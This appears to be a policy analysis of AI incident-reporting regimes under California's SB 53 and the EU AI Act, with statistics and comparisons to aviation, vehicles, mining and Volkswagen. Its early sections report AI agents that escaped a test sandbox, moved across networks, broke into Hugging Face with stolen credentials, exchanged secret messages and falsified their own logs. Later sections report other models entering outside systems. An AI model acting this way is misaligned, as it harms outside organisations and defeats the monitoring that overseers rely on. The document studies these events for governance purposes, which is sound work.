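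OpenAI had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the open internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI's account, reported in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI first thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the research nonprofit METR later judged that they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored.

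Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI. It announced the attack on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions, but did not say whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test some days later and disclosed this the following week. On 23 July a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified it, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

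The disclosure prompted others, including one from Anthropic, which searched more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The test environments were misconfigured and still connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or services that required no login. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time, so a duty to report within 15 days of discovery would not have produced a report until the company searched its records.

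In late August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. About 1,200 agents had found a message board and used it to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that OpenAI gave the researchers access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded.

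### Why California received no report

At a hearing of the state assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. This follows fairly directly from three of the four definitions, because although OpenAI had lost control of its agents, no one died or suffered bodily injury, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion.

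SB 53's definition covering deception is harder to rule out here. According to Mission Local's summary of the METR investigation, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique that subverts the developer's monitoring. Only this category has an exception for evaluations, and it applies to tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The exception therefore doesn't seem to apply, although KQED writes that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

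The incident would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't explain how to judge that. A company could argue that breaking into one website falls far short of an attack that kills 50 people. A regulator could reply that the agents had just shown several of the abilities such an attack would need. Snow gave his view about two weeks before the investigation appeared, but the Office does not seem to have changed its position. It told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

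The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, complained at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A regulator that has received no reports can't tell whether developers have had no incidents, have failed to notice them, or have decided that they fall below the threshold. California's officials learned about the most prominent AI incident of the year from company announcements. The state has since begun to reconsider the threshold. In September the governor asked for ways to cover loss-of-control incidents (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and in November the state published wide-ranging recommendations (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

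### Whether the EU was owed one

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording gives this conclusion some support. It sets no minimum value for serious harm to property and includes indirect harm, so a break-in to a company's production systems could plausibly qualify. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that describes the Hugging Face hack better than anything in SB 53.

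The main objection is that the Act may not apply to the event. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers have argued that this exemption covers OpenAI's test. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the European market, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx.

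The official's reading seems more sensible, since an exemption for testing presumably assumes that the test stays inside the laboratory. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently already been on the market, which also weakens the case for the exemption. But the official's reading makes the duty to report depend on where the escaped model goes. If the agents had broken into a company with no European customers, the same containment failure might not have been reportable. If a developer caught an agent one step before it reached the internet, the AI Office would probably have no right to a report, although the event would reveal almost as much about the model.

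OpenAI's later conduct suggests that a voluntary approach won't reliably fill these gaps. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

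Accounts differ over whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Euractiv states that the company did not report it, while Hennis wrote ten days earlier that it had. Hennis thought the Act did not require a report, because nobody had died, critical infrastructure kept running and no one had described serious damage to property. Euractiv infers from the unreported cases that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Commission could clarify the term by saying which of these events it expects companies to report.

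The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and started by requesting more information from leading developers. By October it had formally asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests and that the Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. In such a case, an incident report is useful mainly because it helps the regulator decide what to ask about first.

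Incidents with many causes are another difficulty. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised draft guidelines for a separate part of the Act, which covers AI systems in high-risk settings such as power grids. The draft assumed that one system causes one incident on one occasion. Their counterexample was a state-linked hacking campaign in 2025, in which the attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own. They also wanted a formal way for users, researchers and employees to report incidents. The Commission has since launched a confidential tool for employees of AI companies, according to Financial Express.

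### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, proposed changes to the American and European rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public had learned of the recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting had not revealed them. The brief recommends that policymakers:

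1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbour arrangements;
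7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Regulators can count near misses when disasters are too rare to count, as they do in nuclear regulation, but near misses are harder to define for software than for aircraft. Models under test try things they shouldn't many thousands of times, and safeguards block most of the attempts. A duty to report all of them would overwhelm the regulator, while a duty to report only "serious" near misses would be as vague as the European definition. A list of observable events would be easier to apply, and could include any case in which a model leaves its test environment without permission, gains access to an outside system or tampers with its own logs. Under such a list, OpenAI would have had to report the sandbox escape even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

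**Training, evaluation and internal use.** A law that counted only incidents involving released models would leave out the period when a developer knows least about what a new model will do. The Hugging Face agents, for example, did their damage during an evaluation. SB 53 covers internal use in principle, as its reporting form shows, but most of what goes wrong there falls below its injury threshold. In the EU, the exemption for research and testing is the obstacle to counting these incidents.

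**Data preservation.** An investigator needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, what it did on each machine, and which alarms went off. Anthropic could find its three old cases only because it still had the records of its evaluation runs. Companies routinely delete such data because there is so much of it. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but its section on incidents has no similar requirement for logs. Copies should also be kept out of the model's reach, because the Hugging Face agents falsified some of their records.

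Hugging Face could see what the attacking agents were doing but not who was running them, and OpenAI took days to make the connection. If agents carried a reliable identifier, the victim could contact the developer at once. An agent that has escaped its controls might remove the identifier, so the developer would also need its own records to compare with the victim's.

A safe harbour lets a company that reports an incident promptly and honestly avoid some of the penalties it would otherwise risk. The reasoning is that the people who know most about a failure also have the most to lose by describing it. The EU's Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not promise leniency. A safe harbour could also let a company escape the consequences of its carelessness by reporting the incident. A pilot could reduce that danger by excluding reckless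 conduct and protecting only the information in the report, so that a regulator could still act on evidence it obtained elsewhere.

The brief's recommendation on independent investigation responds to the limits that OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood. If a company decides which days investigators may study and which questions they may ask, the regulator gets reliable findings on only part of the problem.

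### The objection that filings become a formality

Regulators can collect more reports without learning more. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, warns that SB 53's reporting could become "a mere administrative formality". It gives the example of the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must file even when nothing has changed. The commentary argues that if the Office doesn't analyse these filings and share what it learns, the routine paperwork will obscure real risks.

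The objection is stronger against scheduled compliance data than against incident reports. A company's lawyers can reuse last quarter's summary with small changes, but they can't so easily reuse an account of how 700 agents broke into another firm. The objection also applies to GovAI's proposal for near misses if the definition is too broad. The commentary favours a narrow law, but California received no report about Hugging Face because SB 53 is narrow. A wider duty with a short first report would limit the work of reporting, and the regulator could then demand a full investigation of the few cases that seem important. The regulator would need staff who can identify those cases. The AI Office added 38 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Financial Express.

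### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation has had a system for reporting near misses since 1976. The crash that led to it happened on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

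The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports the next year. NASA had no power to punish them. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Analysts read the reports, remove identifying details, and add a selection to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. By the late 2010s the system was receiving about 100,000 reports a year, and the total has since passed two million.

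If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and sends NASA a report within 10 days, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

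Some of this would transfer to AI. A body without enforcement powers could collect reports from engineers at every developer and circulate the lessons without naming the company. This would also meet GovAI's demand that developers learn from one another's failures, which airlines did not do before the TWA crash. But anonymity is easier in aviation, where hundreds of thousands of people could have written any given report. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of a novel failure might identify the company and even the team. Pilots also report their own mistakes in return for protection, whereas employees of an AI company might be reporting their employer's mistakes and would need protection from the employer.

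### Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered vehicle manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a less capable driver-assistance system, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day. The most serious crashes included those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian. Companies reported less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. In 2025 the agency extended the one-day deadline to five days.

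NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names, although a company can withhold parts of its crash description as confidential business information. The first release, covering about ten months to May 2022, listed 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and 392 of vehicles with driver assistance. Tesla reported 273 of the 392. The agency cautioned against using the figures to rank companies, partly because a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

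The order avoids California's difficulty in deciding whether an event is important enough to report. Whether a crash set off an air bag is a matter of fact, so the company need not judge whether the vehicle showed an increased risk of catastrophe or who was at fault. But the regulator still depends on the company to describe what happened, and a case in San Francisco showed how much a description can leave out.

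On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators the next day.

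California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's public utilities commission and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, which also required the company to submit a corrective plan and report more closely on its operations. That November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

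Cruise had met the deadline, so a count of reported crashes would have correctly included this one. The regulators discovered the omission by comparing the written account with the taxi's video. For an incident inside an AI developer's network, the equivalent of that video would be the logs of the agents' actions, which SB 53 does not require the developer to attach to its report.

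## Drawing conclusions from few and unevenly reported events

Even if every developer obeyed the reporting laws, regulators would have few incidents to count and would not hear about all of them. Simple statistics show how much they can conclude from such data.

### What a clean record shows

A developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe may offer that record as evidence of safety. Suppose each release has the same unknown probability, *p*, of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent. The chance of *n* releases without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean record would be unlikely if *p* were large, so a regulator can rule out large values. By convention, it rules out any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value it can't rule out satisfies

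(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none has a bad reaction, a doctor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 person in 500 would have one. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Twenty releases without a catastrophe are still consistent with a risk of up to about 14% per release, at 95% confidence. The true risk may be much lower, but the record alone can't show this. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and AI developers release far fewer models than that.

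Makers of driverless cars have the same problem, although cars produce much more data. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

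That calculation assumes that nobody dies. If the cars did have fatal crashes, but 20% fewer than human drivers, they would have to travel about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Demonstrating the same improvement in reported crashes of any severity would take 65 million miles, or three years, but the comparison would then depend on how many crashes human drivers fail to report. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not settle the question before the cars went on sale. They recommended that regulators plan from the start to gather evidence through pilot studies, review it and change the safety requirements.

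*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this analysis ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Every company takes many precautions when developing a car, so it is more realistic to ask how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence people already had. The writer and his colleagues still found strong claims hard to prove, because confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

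An invented example shows how much a regulator's conclusion can depend on their initial estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer's models are either safe, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per release, or dangerous, with a 10% chance. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, a regulator who initially thought the two equally likely should believe there is about an 11% chance that the models are dangerous. A regulator who started at 10% should end at about 1.4%. Both have seen the same record, so they would need other evidence to settle their disagreement, such as how well the developer contains its models during tests.

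### Telling a real fall from luck

Less serious incidents may happen often enough to compare yearly counts, and a regulator will want to know whether a new rule has made them rarer. The simplest approach treats the yearly count as a Poisson variable, which assumes that incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the count typically differs from it by about √λ. With an average of 10 incidents a year, a count of 7 or 13 would be unremarkable.

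Suppose incidents fall from 10 in one year to 5 in the next. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to happen in either year. The chance that 5 or fewer would happen in the second year is then the chance of 5 or fewer heads in 15 coin tosses, which is about 0.15 (the one-sided *p*-value). Luck alone would produce a fall at least this large about one time in seven. A fall from 40 to 20 is also a halving, but its *p*-value is about 0.007, so luck is a poor explanation. Starting from 10 incidents, the count would have to drop to 3 before the *p*-value went below the conventional 0.05.

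A regulator can also miss a real improvement. If a rule halved the average from 10 incidents to 5, this test would detect the change at the 5% level only about 28% of the time. A regulator that scrapped every rule without a statistically significant result would scrap many that work.

The assumption of independence often fails for AI, because one flaw in a popular model can affect many customers at once. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a single product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. It treats its totals as counts of reports, not of distinct failures. If each failure produces four reports, a fall from 40 reports to 20 is a fall from 10 failures to 5, which is weak evidence of improvement. A regulator should group reports by cause before counting them, which is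 difficult in California because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report causes.

### Separating safety from reporting

The number of reports a regulator receives also depends on several things besides safety:

reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting.

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the hours that AI agents work. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of use. The last two terms are the chance that someone notices an incident and the chance that the company then reports it. The invented figures below combine these two chances into one share.

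| Illustration | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents (exposure × incident rate) | 100 | 60 |
| Share that companies detect and report | 20% | 50% |
| Reports | 20 | 30 |

A regulator that saw only the reports would think the problem had grown by half, when it had shrunk by 40%. If use of the models had doubled over the same period, the rate per hour of use would have fallen by 70%. Better monitoring, a clearer law, or protection for employees who speak up could make reports rise even as the problem shrinks. Reports can also fall while the problem grows if companies look less carefully or keep quiet, whether or not they mean to deceive anyone.

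To separate these effects, the regulator needs exposure figures, which developers could supply from their usage records, and an estimate of the share of incidents that are reported to it. It could estimate this share by searching a random sample of developers' logs and checking how many of the incidents it finds had already been reported. In the illustration, suppose inspectors find 10 incidents each year, of which companies had already reported 2 in the first year and 5 in the second. The estimated shares are then 20% and 50%, and dividing the number of reports by these shares gives the true totals of 100 and 60.

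In practice, the sample would have to be much larger than 10 incidents. If companies had reported 2 of the 10 incidents that inspectors found, the 95% confidence interval for the share reported would run from about 3% to 56%. The estimated share will also be biased upward if inspectors tend to find the same conspicuous incidents that companies report.

A regulator that can't inspect logs can still estimate a range for the number of incidents. Suppose it believes that companies report between 20% and 50% of them. Then 20 reports could mean 40 to 100 incidents, and 30 reports could mean 60 to 150. These ranges overlap, so the regulator can't tell whether incidents rose or fell. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes bounds of this kind for AI incident data, which widen as the unreported share grows. It describes obtaining audit data from the organisations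 that use AI systems as the most direct way to find the missing denominators.

A reporting bias does less damage if it stays constant. If companies report 30% of incidents every year, the number of reports is too low but its trend is correct. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore prefers trends to totals, provided that the method of measurement doesn't change. Changing the legal definition of an incident breaks this condition. If California lowered its reporting threshold, the count would rise even if the models behaved as before. The state could avoid this problem by also recording, for the first few years after the change, which incidents would have met the old definition.

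Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm in one real case. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Such harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But total conversations on the subject roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. The chatbots had become safer per conversation while total harm increased, and a regulator might reasonably care about either measure.

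These estimates are fragile, partly because they depend on OpenAI's assessment of its own product. OpenAI had published the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning and some figures on how often its models respond well. The researchers assumed that both held for every other chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of users was falling. When they allowed for uncertainty, a model of the trends assigned a 59% probability to exposure having risen while the rate of harm fell, 10% to both having risen, and 32% to no clear classification.

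### Attribution without a control group

Even if the incident rate really did fall after a law took effect, the law may not have caused the fall. Over the same year, developers will have replaced their models, customers will have found new uses for them, and other governments will have changed their own rules. A drug trial accounts for other causes by giving some patients a placebo, but there is no comparable group of unregulated frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues add that it is difficult even to match the available data to the dates of a policy.

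When states adopt a law at different times, researchers can use the states that have not yet adopted it as a control group. They estimate the law's effect by subtracting the change in the states without it from the change in the states with it. This removes any trend that both groups share, such as a general improvement in the models. The method might seem to apply to AI because California's SB 53 took effect a year before New York's RAISE Act.

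Developers sell the same models in every state, so if a company contains its agents better to comply with California's law, New Yorkers benefit just as much. A comparison between states would show almost no effect even if the law worked very well. Incidents during training and testing also happen on a company's own computers, so it makes little sense to assign them to the state where a customer lives.

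Differences between jurisdictions are more useful for studying reporting. Several regulators oversee the same developers, so if one learns of an incident and another doesn't, the models' behaviour can't explain the difference. For example, OpenAI notified the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack, but California received no report. Once New York's law applies, its first year of data could show how much a 72-hour deadline changes what companies report.

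**Comparison across developers.** SB 53's heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so a researcher could compare companies just above and just below it, but there are too few for a convincing result. Suppose three of six developers come under a new duty, and all three then have fewer incidents than any of the others. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20. With four developers, two in each group, it would occur one time in six. Companies of different sizes also differ in many other ways, and a smaller one may have built its product on a larger one's model, in which case a flaw in the model would cause incidents at both.

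Rankings of developers would be even less reliable. When analysts ranked major American airlines by passengers' risk of death over three overlapping decades, a different airline was safest each time, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two periods. Fatal crashes were so rare that the rankings mostly reflected luck.

A regulator could randomly choose which teams, test runs or customers' deployments to inspect closely, then compare their later incidents with those of the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike on average, and one large developer could supply hundreds of deployments to compare. But if inspectors find a flaw in the model, the developer will probably fix it everywhere. The uninspected deployments would then improve too, and the experiment would underestimate the benefit of inspection. It would work better for problems specific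 to one deployment, such as a test environment left connected to the internet.

### When near misses predict disasters

The most common argument for counting near misses comes from Herbert Heinrich's studies of industrial accidents in the 1930s. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 events that injure nobody. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and concluded that removing the causes of small events would also prevent deaths. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, and later studies disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes.

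Mining provides unusually good evidence because American law requires mines to report certain events even when nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, hoisting equipment failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident in the next. Each extra near miss raised the odds of a fatal accident by 8%, and each permanently disabling injury multiplied them by 6.6.

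Much of this effect disappeared after adjustment for the hours people worked at each mine and for other types of incident. A near miss then raised the odds of a death by only 2%, and a disabling injury by 37%. Less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths. Large mines have more of every kind of accident, so raw counts partly measure size. An AI developer with many users will likewise have more near misses, so a regulator has to adjust for exposure before treating the number as a warning.

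Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, found a similar effect in 24,910 mines between 2006 and 2017. Each near miss raised the odds of a fatal event the following year by 3%, adjusted for hours worked. In the year after a death, a mine reported 1.67 times as many near misses as expected, but injuries did not change significantly. One plausible explanation is that the mines had not become more dangerous, but people who had just lost a colleague reported more of what they saw. A rise in reported near misses can therefore be a sign of danger or of better reporting.

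In aviation, minor events have sometimes been a misleading guide to the risk of death. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the number of accidents and incidents per 100,000 domestic flights in the United States doubled, while a passenger's risk of death per flight fell by about two thirds. Among major American airlines in the early 1990s, those with more incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlation was weak (−0.10) and, with so few fatal crashes, may be due to chance, but it does not support a simple accident triangle, in which more minor events mean more fatal ones. An airline that records problems carefully could well look worse when judged by its incident count.

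Near misses are useful only if companies act on them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when the signs of risk were obvious. The study covered 64 carriers between 1990 and 2007, according to *Airlines don't learn enough from near-miss incidents*, a news report on the research. Aviation has a well-developed system for sharing confidential reports, so AI companies can't be expected to do better by default.

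These studies suggest that a near miss predicts serious harm when it follows the same path as a disaster and stops short through luck or a last safeguard. For example, a roof fall in an empty tunnel would have killed anyone who was there. Counts that mix many unrelated minor events predict much less. An agent that leaves its test environment and takes over another company's computers is stronger evidence of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control than repeated cases of chatbots inventing legal cases, because only the agent has completed several steps that such a loss of control would probably need.

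Regulators can't test these connections statistically for AI. The second mining study needed nearly 25,000 mines and 413 fatal events to detect an effect of 3%. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and no catastrophes, so regulators still have to argue for each connection separately, in enough detail for other experts to check it.

### What the existing databases can support

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. The largest include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They cover far more incidents than the few that developers must report by law, but they over-represent events that journalists find interesting.

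*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. It notes that incident databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet. This could be because OpenAI's products are dangerous, because very many people use them, or because journalists write about them a lot, and the count can't show which.

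Changes in the number of reported incidents over time are just as ambiguous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents as public interest in AI grows, but individual failures get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably the much larger effect, but nobody has measured either.

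Duplicate entries can make cases appear to surge. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A rise from one to three has a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.31, so it is no evidence of an increase. The researchers needed other data, chiefly OpenAI's, to assess the trend.

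*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection that focuses on AI agents, has a similar problem. Its largest block of records comes from a single independent research site, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in it than secretive ones. It also has no denominator, because it samples published reports and doesn't count how many times agents run. People seldom report that a safeguard worked, so a regulator can't use the registry to calculate how often safeguards fail.

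These databases are useful for showing that a kind of failure exists. One well-documented case of an agent falsifying its logs proves that this can happen and justifies a test for it. The databases can also provide a minimum figure for harm, if someone has verified the cases and removed the duplicates. But they contain only what people have published or volunteered, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that this makes causes harder to identify. For example, investigators would need the developer's internal records to find out whether a failure resulted from bad instructions to the people who rated the model's answers.

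Deliberate misuse is the hardest to track. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attacks and failed attempts go unreported. For cyberattacks, which SB 53 lists as a possible cause of catastrophe, a regulator would need developers' records of the attempts they detected and some way to check how many they missed.

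## How developers game the indicators

A developer can improve an indicator by making its models safer, but there are usually easier ways to improve it. Pressure to improve an indicator can also reduce safety even when nobody cheats.

### Two tasks and one measurement

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher's employer can test pupils' basic skills, for example, but not their curiosity. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time and attention, paying the teacher more for higher test scores draws effort away from everything else.

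The same can happen between a regulator and a developer. Let *a* be the developer's effort on something the regulator scores, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and let *b* be its effort to find hazards that nobody has a test for. In this invented example, the company has its own reasons to do both, such as its reputation, and they are worth 6 per unit of effort. The regulator adds a reward of *s* for each unit of *a*. After subtracting the cost of the effort, the company maximises

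(6 + *s*)*a* + 6*b* − ½*a*² − ½*b*² − ½*ab*.

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The last term makes the tasks compete, because the same engineers do both and more work on one makes the other more expensive. Setting the derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* to zero gives

*a* = 4 + 4*s*/3 and *b* = 4 − 2*s*/3.

| Reward *s* | Measured effort *a* | Unmeasured effort *b* | Safety if both matter equally (*a* + *b*) | Safety if hidden hazards matter three times as much (*a* + 3*b*) |
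|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

As the reward rises from 0 to 6, effort on the measured task (*a*) triples and work on hidden hazards (*b*) stops. Three units of reward add four units of *a* and remove two of *b*, so the reward makes the public less safe if a unit of *b* matters more than twice as much as a unit of *a*. The regulator can't tell from the score whether it does, because the score triples either way.

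Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be best to offer no reward for the measured task, even when the measurement is accurate. They used this to explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries. But the conclusion depends on the agent doing some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. If a developer would never have looked for hidden hazards, rewarding the measured task diverts no effort from that search. The model's case against putting pressure on developers is therefore strongest for conscientious ones.

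### Forms of gaming and their traces

In the example, the score rises because the company does more of the work that the score measures. Companies can also raise a score without doing that work, and most ways to do so leave some trace in the data.

| Form | What the developer does | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Runs many tests and publishes the best result | More tests than published results; scores fall when someone repeats the test |
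| Narrow reading of definitions | Interprets a rule so that its own case falls outside, or stays just below a threshold | Cases cluster just outside the definition or just under the limit |
| Tuning to the test | Improves performance on the test's particular format or conditions | A gap between the known test and a fresh one, which grows over time |
| Under-reporting | Looks for fewer incidents or files fewer reports | Logs, victims or other regulators reveal incidents that the company did not report |
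| Rewriting its own standard | Weakens a commitment before it would have to keep it | Changes to the text shortly before a release or after a missed commitment |

All these traces can have innocent explanations. Response times may cluster just under a limit because people hurried to meet it, which was the purpose of the limit. A regulator can use a trace to decide where to look, but usually needs a second source of information to establish what happened. In the best-documented cases from other industries, the firms did not control that second source.

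### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen struggled to build a diesel engine that met the American limit on nitrogen oxides and that customers would want to buy. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars with software that detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

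In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, both passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road.

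Only three cars were tested, but the gap was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that it said would fix them. California's air regulator retested the repaired cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

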